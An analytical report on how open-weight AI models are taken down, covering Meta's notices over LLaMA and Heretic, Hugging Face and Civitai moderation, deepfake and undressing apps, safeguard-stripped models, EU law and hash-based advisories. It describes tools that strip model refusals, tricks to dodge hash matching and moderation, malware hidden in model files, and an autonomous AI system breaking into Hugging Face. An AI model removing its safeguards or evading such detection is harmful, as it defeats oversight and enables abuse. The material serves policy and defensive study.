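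The DMCA also prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools to do so, but this probably doesn't help against models stripped of their safeguards. Even if refusal training counts as a lock, someone who has downloaded the weights already has access to everything in them, as Henderson and Lemley point out. The Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning it in ways that avoid them, is not circumvention under the law. GitHub has technical and legal experts review complaints about circumvention tools, and leaves the project online when they can't tell whether a claim is valid.

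### Meta's notice to GitHub

Meta sent its best-known notice on 20 March 2023, about two and a half weeks after the LLaMA leak. An agent, OpSec Online, wrote it for Meta. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), preserved in a mirror of GitHub's archive, identifies LLaMA as the copyrighted work only by a link to Meta's announcement. It lists a single repository, llama-dl, as the infringing location.

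GitHub nevertheless processed the notice against 403 repositories. Other users had made copies of llama-dl, known as forks, in their own accounts. GitHub doesn't normally disable forks along with the original, and expects the sender to investigate and list them. But when a network of forks has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them if the sender states that it has reviewed a representative number and believes that all or most infringe to the same extent as the original. OpSec's letter includes this statement, almost word for word from GitHub's guide. By 21 March the notice was in the public archive, with a comment from GitHub giving the total number of repositories.

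The notice claimed rights in the weights, but the repository almost certainly contained code for downloading them rather than the weights themselves. The repository's name suggests this, and the letter's wording, "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property, would cover either. Hosting is also unlikely because the largest LLaMA takes up about 130 GB at two bytes per parameter, and GitHub blocks ordinary files above 100 MB.

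If the 403 copies Meta removed contained only a download script, the weights themselves stayed at the sources the script downloaded from. The takedown still had some value, because a script that fetches everything with one command helps people who wouldn't know what to do with a torrent, and those are the casual users a takedown might discourage. But anyone who had already run the script kept the model, and other people could write a new script without copying the old one.

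The legal basis was also less direct than Meta implied in its letter. Meta presumably had no copyright in a script that somebody else wrote, so its complaint was in effect that the script helped others copy LLaMA. Cox v. Sony has since narrowed liability for that kind of help. A script whose only purpose is to fetch LLaMA might still count as tailored to infringement, but only if copying the weights is infringement.

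According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up on its takedown requests as LLaMA spread and people began to contest them. They cite only the notice itself, which can't show what Meta did afterwards. Their account is still plausible, because by July 2023 Meta had released Llama 2 for most commercial uses and had much less reason to go after copies of the older model.

### Hugging Face's register

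Hugging Face keeps a public dataset of the takedown notices it receives. A copy from November 2025 has 15 entries, dated from 28 June 2022 to 4 July 2024, with five in each calendar year. Meta's entry about LLaMA is dated 6 March 2023, three days after the torrent link appeared and two weeks before the letter to GitHub.

AI companies account for up to six of the entries, with two for Stability AI and one each for Silero, NovelAI, Meta and Suno. The Suno file is named "Suno-User", so the company may not have been the sender. Other requesting parties include the New York Times, the Pokémon Company, Rettighedsalliancen (a Danish rights group that appears twice) and diu.mil, the web domain of the US military's Defense Innovation Unit. Three entries give the requesting party as "so-vits-svc", which is voice-cloning software and so can't be the actual sender. Two of those have Xi Jinping's name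 in the file name, so they probably concern imitations of his voice.

The list gives only a date, a name and a file for each entry, so it can't be used to measure how often notices remove models. It doesn't show whether Hugging Face complied, how long that took, whether the uploader sent a counter-notice, or whether the same weights soon reappeared under another name. Some complaints may have been about datasets or demonstration apps rather than models. The individual notices would fill some of these gaps, but they come from one side of each dispute.

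The list also has no entries for the 16 months before November 2025, although the site kept growing. It seems more likely that Hugging Face stopped updating the list or dealt with complaints in other ways than that nobody sent a valid notice. Even an up-to-date list would leave out letters that rights holders send straight to uploaders and removals under the platform's own rules. Hugging Face therefore received at least fifteen notices, but the count doesn't show how many succeeded.

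### The notice to Heretic

In 2026 Meta acted against derivatives of Llama. Heretic is a free software project that makes a tool for removing safeguards from language models and publishes some of the resulting models. In May it announced that a services company representing Meta had emailed it a legal notice. In response, the project removed all Llama derivatives from the weight repositories it controlled, according to its statement as reported in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. It also sought hosting elsewhere.

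The project complied grudgingly. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project's statement congratulated Llama on being among the 200 best language models, behind 168 others from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard, and mentioned the lawsuits and investigations that Meta faces over how it made Llama.

Neither account gives the legal ground for the notice, which could have been copyright, the licence or both. No court had to decide whether Meta owns anything in a modified Llama. Meta's representative wrote to the project directly, so the DMCA's timetable for counter-notice and restoration did not apply. The project could remove the files or risk being sued by one of the largest companies in the world, and most volunteers in that position would remove them even if they thought they would win.

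So the recipient complied fully with the notice, but this probably had little effect on the supply of safeguard-stripped models. PulseAugur's *Heretic tool removes Llama 3.3 guardrails, sees 13M downloads*, an automated summary of a Financial Times article, reports more than 3,500 models made with the tool and 13 million downloads of them. It doesn't break these figures down by original model or uploader. If a tenth of the models were Llama derivatives (an invented share) and Meta got all of them removed from every site, nine-tenths would remain. Many of those are presumably based on models with Apache or MIT licences, whose developers have no comparable claim.

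If 168 models really do rank above Llama, as in the joke about the leaderboard, a person who loses access to a version of Llama with its safeguards removed can switch to a derivative of a higher-ranked model.

### Whom a notice reaches

Notices work on people and companies that the sender can identify and that have something to lose in court. A business with a Llama derivative in its product will usually stop using it if Meta's lawyers write to it, so notices are one of the few measures that can affect existing copies. A large US host will remove the model's page. A volunteer who publishes under a known name will often comply too, as happened with Heretic.

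Moving files to another country offers only partial protection from legal notices. The EU has its own notice rules for platforms, and the GEITje case suggests that European rights holders can be persuasive without relying on a US statute. Removal is harder when a host ignores foreign complaints or its local courts don't enforce them. With a torrent, the sender of a notice has to pursue individual users, most of whom it can't identify.

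If a cooperative platform removes a model, an anonymous uploader is unlikely to send a counter-notice, because that requires giving an address and accepting the jurisdiction of a US court. The removed copy therefore tends to stay down, but the uploader can open a new account and upload the model again under a different name or at a different precision. The developer then has to find the new copy and send another notice. GitHub may close the accounts of repeat infringers, but this slows them down only if GitHub can tell that the new account belongs to the same person.

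A notice can't affect people who keep a copy offline. Casual misusers may give up if the first few pages they try are gone, but the developer has to keep those pages down for as long as people are searching. Every notice also relies on copyright in the weights, which no court has yet recognised. A developer that expects to send notices should therefore decide before release whether to attach conditions to the licence, since it can't impose them later on copies already released under Apache or MIT.

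## Removal by hosting platforms

A hosting platform can remove a model without a copyright claim or a court order, because its users accept terms that let the company decide what it hosts. It can remove a model for being dangerous or abusive, even if the licence allows anyone to share it. But the platform has to find the model and be willing to remove it, and in the best-documented cases at least one of these conditions was not met.

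### From upload to removal

Anyone with an account can publish a model on Hugging Face, and most checks happen after publication. Uploaders agree to follow a content policy dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary, listed no changes to the policy as of 21 October 2026.

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors, other people's private information and infringements of intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. It also bans sexual content made without explicit consent or used for harassment, and content that is unlawful, fraudulent or deliberately deceptive. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, says the policy also bans models meant to disrupt or break into computer systems or to generate malicious code.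 Another clause requires users to minimise, before uploading, the risk that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this clause as being for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate machine-learning content outside the listed categories, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

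After upload, automated scanners check the files for malicious code. heise online's *Hugging Face* names three of them: ClamAV, ProtectAI and Picklescan. Picklescan checks files in the pickle format, which can run Python code when someone loads the model. The scanners missed two malicious models whose makers had compressed the files with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, and Picklescan apparently did not recognise one of them as a pickle file.

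Attackers have also hidden malware in GGUF files, which are commonly used to run language models at home. A researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones with a combined 2,428 downloads, according to a Russian report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In one campaign, attackers had added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the model file that the software running the model doesn't read. They had also changed the conversation template so that every answer began with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract and start the program.

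All these scans look for harmful code. They don't test whether a model will write ransomware or undress a person in a photograph, so a model can pass every scan and still breach the policy.

For that kind of breach, Hugging Face relies heavily on reports. According to its help page *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. A public discussion suits a dispute about a broken file or a missing licence, but it is awkward for someone reporting a model that makes sexual deepfakes of her, and it may alert other people to save the files before they disappear. Users can also email the company's safety team.

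Staff can then remove or disable the content and suspend or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email. Disabling a page stops new downloads from it, but copies under other accounts stay online until someone reports them too. Download software usually keeps a local cache, so a program that has already fetched the model may keep using it without its owner noticing the removal.

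### How fast a platform has to be

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information. An account named Open-OSS posted an imitation on Hugging Face, copying OpenAI's description almost word for word. The page's instructions were to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole browser data, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets (The Hacker News, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the security company HiddenLayer identified the page as malicious on 7 May. Hugging Face disabled the page, which had reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

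Nobody knows how many people this affected. HiddenLayer believes the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the page look trustworthy. If, for illustration, one download in a hundred was genuine, about 2,400 people got the files in those 18 hours, and each further hour online would have added about 135. Removal did not help people who had already run the script. HiddenLayer told them to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and change every password stored on it.

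Faster scanning might not have caught the final program, which was never in the repository. The script got its instructions from a public text-storage website, so the attackers could switch malware without changing the repository. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script.

Some attackers plan for removal. At the end of November 2026, the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages, spread over 175 accounts, that advertised fake tools for cheating in games. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them, but JFrog thinks the attackers expect a page to last no more than a couple of days and have the next batch ready by then (TechRadar, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*). In an earlier campaign that spread Android malware through Hugging Face, a new repository with the same code appeared as soon as the old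 one was gone (TechRadar, *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*).

Malware is still the easiest case for a platform to decide. A researcher can run the file and show that it steals passwords, the victims include the platform's own users, and nobody argues that the page should stay up. Platforms have acted more slowly and less completely against models that work as their makers intended.

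### Civitai and the payment processors

Civitai is a site where people share image-generating models. Many of its files are LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a general image generator to a particular style, object or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of model listings on Civitai and Hugging Face, identified almost 35,000 add-ons and other variants for making deepfakes of particular people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the variants, 96% targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

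Civitai changed its rules under pressure from its payment processors. It first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, stopped people earning money from content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. On 22 May 2025 it announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including public figures and non-sexual images. The announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and set a deadline of that same week. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

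The ban succeeded on Civitai itself. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that the site deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. But Civitai still let uploaders access their files for a short period, and users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord before the ban. Hundreds of members found models, shared them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using software that moved them in batches.

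In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the archive's models had names like "LORA" or "Test model" on Hugging Face, so a search for a celebrity's name found nothing. A separate website indexed the models, and visitors could enter a model's old name, former address or hash to get sample pictures and a link to the copy. 404 Media looked up the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models on that website and found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

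If the list had about 50,000 models, roughly a tenth had a traceable copy in the archive within two months. The ban therefore probably did more than move the models elsewhere, especially for casual users who had never heard of the archive. However, volunteers presumably saved popular models first, so that tenth could account for much more than a tenth of the use. The archiving was also still going on.

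Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after that story the models were still up, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found at least one designed to make sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. Transformer's reporters sent the company links to every model they had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them, but a video model of the same actress was still available, and the company had not banned the accounts behind most of the uploads. Its spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it.

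Removing only the reported addresses made little sense here. A few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and one of them named the archive project in its profile. Staff could have started with everything those accounts had posted, or compared the files' hashes with those in Civitai's records.

Hugging Face's rules made its decision harder than Civitai's. They ban non-consensual sexual content but do not explicitly ban models of real people, and a LoRA that reproduces somebody's face does not have to produce anything sexual. Civitai banned all models of real people, so its moderators did not have to guess what a user intended. But that ban also removes harmless uses. Two of the deleted Civitai models imitated Vladimir Putin, and people could have used them to mock him.

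Payment companies can clearly force changes that years of press coverage did not. They had the same effect on another site, Tensor.Art, which "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. This pressure works on sites that need card payments for the content in question, so Hugging Face, which earns its money elsewhere, probably has much less to fear. Payment companies also act in their own commercial interests, and a user whose lawful model disappears cannot appeal to them.

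There is still a good case for acting at platform level, because distribution is concentrated on a few sites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a small number of models, including Wan 2.x, account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and that a small number of platforms, including Civitai, distribute most of their variants. If Civitai and Hugging Face had applied the same rule in the same week, the archivists would have had to find a less convenient host.

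### Apps that run on the platform

A person who downloads a LoRA still needs suitable software and a computer that can run it. Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small apps that run a model in the browser, often for free. Disabling a Space stops its use as well as its distribution, so a platform has far more control over a Space than over a file that people run at home.

In *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics studied how Hugging Face uses this control. The study combined three tests, each with its own sample.

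For the first, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026 and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces in the sample, only 3% (about fifteen) filtered their output, and none filtered the prompts or pictures that users submit. This method could miss a filter inside an outside service that the app calls, but that seems very unlikely to change the result much.

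The second test covered the models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model a picture of a woman, which was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone, and asked for the same pose and face "but topless". Seven of the nine complied without the researchers having to bypass a safeguard.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers then published decoy image-editing Spaces, with no sexual branding, that recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The researchers classified the requests with a language model, checked a subset by hand, and counted 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, which is about 61% of all submissions. Women were 95% of the people targeted this way. Among the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

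Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for explicit use of such Spaces, since they did nothing to attract that use. But the figure could also be too high, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count as another submission. People with ordinary editing jobs also have plenty of other services, many of which refuse to undress people, so the figure describes requests to a few new apps and can't be extended to Hugging Face as a whole. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Even if the true share were half as large, though, it would be a serious problem for a feature that almost nobody filters.

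WIRED reported that some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after it contacted Hugging Face, although it could not tell whether the two were connected. On 30 July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the company (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She cited reported statements by Hugging Face that there was a "gap" in some developers' adoption of safeguards and that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. She asked the company to say by 20 August what it had tried and how many Spaces it had removed.

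The claim of impossibility is partly right, because Spaces contain whatever code their makers wrote and no single filter will fit all of them. But Hugging Face could find the apps that undress people by testing them, without watching every request. Bouchaud and Faddoul did this in August in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery). They found that 83% of the 55 most trending image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework that lets other software operate the app automatically. A tester can submit a picture, measure whether the face in the result matches the original, and use a second program to check for nudity. Their system found several Spaces that could undress people.

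The test has gaps. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be, and a nudity detector misses sexual poses in which the person is clothed. The test also doesn't work on apps that can generate a celebrity's face without an uploaded picture, but this gap matters less because 96% of the requests for such images in the decoy experiment involved people who weren't public figures. A platform could run the test on the few hundred most popular image-editing Spaces and ask their makers to add a filter or have the page removed.

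### Models without safeguards

Language models that no longer refuse requests are a harder case, since the same model can help both criminals and security researchers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported on 11 November that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", about one in 450 of the over 2.9 million models on the site at the time. The count depends on uploaders' labels, so it leaves out unlabelled altered models, and it probably includes many quantized copies of the same derivative.

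According to 何, whose report summarises the same article, Hugging Face removed one such model in early October, a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that Audnai had made and advertised for "offensive cyber operations". Other Audnai models stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 derivative that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader claimed to have successfully tested a GLM-5.3 derivative on writing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. 何 also cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts, and complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. The report includes no reply from Hugging Face.

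One removal among 6,500 models doesn't give a removal rate, because Hugging Face may have taken down others that nobody wrote about, and most of the 6,500 have no special connection with hacking. Audnai's removed model and its surviving one had the same base and weakened safeguards, and differed most obviously in how they were advertised. If Hugging Face staff decide by the description, an uploader can avoid removal by editing the page.

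Like renaming a Llama derivative, using a blander page would make the model harder for both casual users and the platform to find, but would not change what the model can do.

GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* explains that reviewers consider a project's configuration and marketing, its documentation, the sites it links to and the kind of support its maintainers give. Taking presentation into account is sensible for software, because intent is often the only difference between a test tool and a weapon. For AI models, a platform could also test the most downloaded altered versions with a standard set of harmful requests and review those that are both capable and compliant, however their makers describe them.

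### Consistency

Removal decisions can look uneven from outside. In late 2023, Hugging Face removed several voice models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing. A co-founder, who removed one of them personally, said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models that did essentially the same with President Joe Biden's voice stayed online. A few weeks before the removals, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site.

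The company may have been trying to please the Chinese government, or its staff may only have dealt with the complaints they received, and perhaps nobody complained about the Biden models. The second explanation is less sinister, but acting only on complaints is not much better as a policy, because it gives most protection to those who have somebody to complain for them, such as heads of state and film studios. Most of the women in the AI Forensics decoy experiment did not know that anyone had submitted their picture, so they could not have complained.

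The stated reason for the removal was impersonation without consent. If that is enough, Hugging Face should also have removed the Biden models and, later, the thousands of models from Civitai. A published list of removals with reasons would let outsiders check whether staff treat similar models alike.

### The case for hosting altered models

Hugging Face has defended limited intervention on principle. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company made consent a core value but promised to encourage users to resolve disputes among themselves, "intervening only when necessary". Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that open development spreads power and lets more people examine models for harm, but admits that it leaves less control over risks. Chief executive Clément Delangue said in November 2026 that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to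 zero, and presented open models as part of the answer to AI's risks, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

Research is the most common defence of safeguard-stripped models. Scientists studying how refusal works need models with and without it, and testers need an unrestricted version to find out what a misuser could achieve. 何 reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the Heretic tool, told Transformer that most demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann is hardly neutral, and download counts can't show whether he is right because they don't record why anyone wanted the file.

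A better-documented example comes from security work. When an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also meant that they did not have to send stolen credentials to an outside provider.

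The episode is a strong argument for having open weights available in an emergency, but a weaker one for hosting models stripped of their safeguards. Hugging Face does not describe its copy of GLM-5.2 as altered, and the ordinary release evidently complied with enough requests for the task. The company also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The third ground is lawful expression. Many people use uncensored models to write erotic or violent fiction, or to joke about politicians, and a platform that removed every such model would remove a lot of legal speech. Even Bouchaud and Semenzin object only to sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them, not to pornography in general. This defence applies well to an uncensored model used to write stories, but hardly to an add-on made to generate nude images of a named woman.

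The experts 何 quotes disagree about how to weigh the risks and benefits of stripped models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, sees obvious risks in giving them away but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, would like something between a fully controlled model and one with almost no restrictions.

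Instead of removing the most capable stripped models, a platform could require people to apply to download them. The LLaMA leak shows that determined people would get around this. It could work fairly well against casual misusers, as long as they can't easily find an ungated copy, and it would delay security professionals by a day or two. However, the platform would have to decide who counts as a professional, and application forms are unfair to independent researchers.

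### What the Digital Services Act adds

Every decision so far has been at the platform's discretion. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 limits that discretion. Its main rules have applied to hosting services since February 2024, and Hugging Face evidently considers itself covered. According to ConductAtlas, the platform's policy gives EU users access to an out-of-court dispute body and names a contact point for national authorities.

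Under the Act's notice-and-action rules, a host must let anyone report illegal content electronically. The sender explains why the content is illegal and gives its exact location. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the sender the result. If the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about the content. It can then lose its protection from liability unless it acts quickly.

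Unlike an American copyright notice, this kind of notice can report any illegal content, and the sender need not own the copyright. A woman who finds a Space built to make fake nude images of her could send one. The host must give uploaders its reasons for a removal. Larger platforms must also offer an internal complaints process and give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has recognised for their expertise.

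The main limit on these duties is that they cover only illegal content. A breach of Hugging Face's own policy does not trigger them, and EU law does not ban a language model merely because it no longer refuses harmful requests. However, an EU ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual sexual images, or that lack reasonable safeguards against them, applies from 2 December 2026. Notices about undressing apps should then be much harder to ignore.

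The Act does not require platforms to monitor everything they host, and each notice must identify a particular location, so every re-upload needs a new notice, as under American copyright law. The provision on repeat offenders is probably more useful against a project like the Civitai archive. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable time. If a court or regulator accepted that the archived models were manifestly illegal, Hugging Face would have to apply this rule to the handful of accounts that uploaded most of them.

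## Hash lists, signatures and security advisories

A hash identifies a file by its contents, on any site and under any name, whereas a takedown notice covers one location. A platform with a list of hashes can check everything it stores for known dangerous files in a single search, and a company can do the same on its own machines, but a hash matches only exact copies of a file.

### What a hash can recognise

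SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and comparing the two hashes doesn't show that the files are related. No one knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash, or to reconstruct a file from its hash. Someone can therefore publish the hash of a dangerous model without publishing the model.

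Accidental matches are not a concern. For n different files, the chance that any two share a SHA-256 hash is roughly:

chance of an accidental match ≈ n² / 2²⁵⁷

With a billion files this is about 4 in 10⁶⁰, so a match is as good as proof that two files are identical.

Hash lists are hard to keep complete because they need so many hashes. Suppose a developer publishes a model in five weight files (the numbers in this example are invented). A warning about that release needs five hashes, one per file. Renaming the files or moving them to another account doesn't change the hashes, because a hash depends only on a file's contents. But if somebody saves the same weights again as eight smaller files, the list needs eight more hashes, although no parameter has changed. If a volunteer makes six quantized copies of one file each, it needs another six. If three people then fine-tune the model, and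 each publishes five full-precision files and six single-file quantized copies, it needs another 33, for a total of 52. Qwen has more than 113,000 derivatives, so at five files each, a complete list for that family would need over half a million hashes.

Hash lists work much better for add-ons to image generators. An adapter is usually one small file, and people share it unchanged. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict, and 22,806 of them were LoRA adapters.

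Avoiding a match on purpose is easy. Files in the common safetensors format start with a short text header, and adding a word to it changes the hash but not the weights. A platform could ignore the header and hash only the parameters, but an uploader could then change one parameter by an amount too small to affect the model. Hash lists are therefore useful against people who don't know about them or have a reason to leave the files unchanged.

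### Tracing the models removed from Civitai

The people who archived Civitai's deleted models had such a reason. They had renamed the files on Hugging Face, and hashes were one way their users could look up a particular model.

The Zurich researchers' list gave the SHA-256 hash, name and old address of each deleted model. 404 Media used the list to trace the copies through the archivists' website, but the hashes weren't the only way to find them, and 404 Media did not compare the hashes directly with the files on Hugging Face. A direct comparison by Hugging Face would not have depended on an index that the archivists might take down.

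*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that copies may also survive on users' own machines and in private channels. A hash list helps there only if the machine's owner chooses to use it.

Wang and colleagues later measured how many banned models remained available by studying CivArchive, a website that indexes models from other sites and publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 models they collected there, 997 had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through CivArchive. Many of CivArchive's download links led to Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues found 3,820 mirrored files in 942 repositories, uploaded by only 424 accounts.

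About 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one, which leaves moderators who rely on descriptions and user reports with almost no information. Hash matching works equally well without a description. About a third of the repositories each held more than 100 model files, so one match could lead staff to many other files worth checking.

Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share identifiers or hashes of models that break their rules, and tell each other when they remove one. This would fix a weakness, but the list would need to give the reason for each entry. The study counts a model as harmful if any of seven major platforms prohibits or restricts its purpose, a definition that covers a lot of ordinary pornography and fan art of copyrighted characters. A platform that allows erotic drawings may still want to know about add-ons for undressing real women, but it couldn't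 tell which entries those were from hashes alone.

### From a warning to a blocked file

For an advisory to be useful, somebody has to identify the dangerous model, compute the hashes of its files, and publish them with a severity rating and instructions. The platforms and companies that store models then have to compare the published hashes with those of their own files and block or replace any files that match.

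For files that contain malicious code, security companies already do much of this. Protect AI, for example, runs Insights DB, a public database of unsafe models on Hugging Face. The company flagged a small model, uploaded by the user lxyuan, that classifies text as positive or negative. The model, which had over 655,000 downloads, uses the pickle format, so loading it can run arbitrary code.

The warning was public, but users mostly did not check it against the models they had, and many projects continued to refer to the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found it in 449 open-source repositories and 82 Spaces. Five of the repositories published ready-to-run software packages that included it. Other users had fine-tuned 24 new models from it, only four of which had moved to the safer safetensors format.

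Developers of ordinary software can use tools that check a project's components against published advisories. For example, pip-audit does this for Python projects and lists the components with known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues write that equivalent tools for AI models either don't exist or aren't mature, and that developers get no warning when a program loads a model with a known problem.

Hash matching is more advanced on platforms. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, announced that its results would appear on Hugging Face, the largest model platform. When somebody opens a file's page, Hugging Face looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database and shows whether the file is known to be clean or malicious. To do the same for dangerous weights, Hugging Face would need a different list and would have to decide what to do with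 a match.

Several other companies scan files directly for malicious code. Cisco has said it will scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face. JFrog's scanner checks public models every few hours and continuously updates a database of known malicious ones, according to the company's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner that checks a Hugging Face repository when a customer enters its address, though the company's *Scan a Hugging Face Model* says the scanner doesn't support private repositories.

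The scanners sometimes disagree. JFrog warns that Hugging Face can label a model dangerous when JFrog does not, and vice versa. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code in model weights is not always malicious. A company that follows these warnings has to decide which scanner to trust and whether to block a model on a single warning.

It is much less clear who would publish the advisory for weights that are dangerous because of what they can do. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues name an organization that publishes a list of hashes for such weights. The developer could publish one because it knows the original files best, though it usually has no list of users to warn. Civitai could too, since it has hashes of everything it removed. A government testing institute could also examine a stripped model and publish the result.

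Severity is also harder to rate for a language model than for malware. A researcher can show that a file steals passwords, but the danger of a model without safeguards depends on who uses it and what else they could use. Tse and colleagues found no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models when they wrote their framework. The framework's red, yellow and green zones could serve as a rough severity scale if other organisations agreed to use it.

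There is also an argument against making the list public, because some people look for the most capable model without safeguards, whereas nobody looks for a file that will steal their own passwords. A public list would tell people seeking such models which ones experts consider most dangerous, and the hashes would let them check that a copy from an unknown source is genuine. The Civitai archive already let its users make this check. Platforms could instead exchange the list privately, but then an uploader could not see why a file had matched or easily challenge a mistake, and small platforms might not get the list. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria and the number of entries but share the hashes only with hosts.

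### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

The rest of the study by Nguyen and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether developers act on warnings. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Insights DB listed as unsafe in January 2026. Some could run hidden code when loaded or contained unsafe operations that run during use. Others had backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave on particular inputs.

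The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. There were 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces and had 419 recorded derivatives.

To see how developers used the models, the researchers analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They turned each file into a graph of how data moves through the program, then used an algorithm to find the most frequent patterns around the model names. None of these patterns contained a hash comparison or any other check of where the model came from. When code tested a condition before loading a model, the test served another purpose, such as checking whether a copy was already on the disk.

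A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the program. The most frequently referenced model, with 976 references, was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software tests. For some of the models, the researchers also examined the loading instructions and found 553 places where the code would load a flagged model in a way that left it open to the reported flaw. That is stronger evidence of exposure than a name alone, but it doesn't show that anyone ran the code or suffered an attack.

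The absence of checks is also not conclusive. The algorithm looked for common patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects made. A company might also check a model once, when copying it to an internal server, and that check wouldn't appear near the model's name in public code. Still, if checking were normal practice, at least one common pattern should have included it.

The study can't show whether the warnings had any effect, because it took one snapshot. Some developers may have removed a model after it was flagged, and their projects would no longer appear in the search. Others may have added a model before the warning and then abandoned the project. Measuring the effect would require repeated searches before and after a warning. Ideally, these would also cover similar unflagged models, because without that comparison it's unclear whether 22.1% is high or low.

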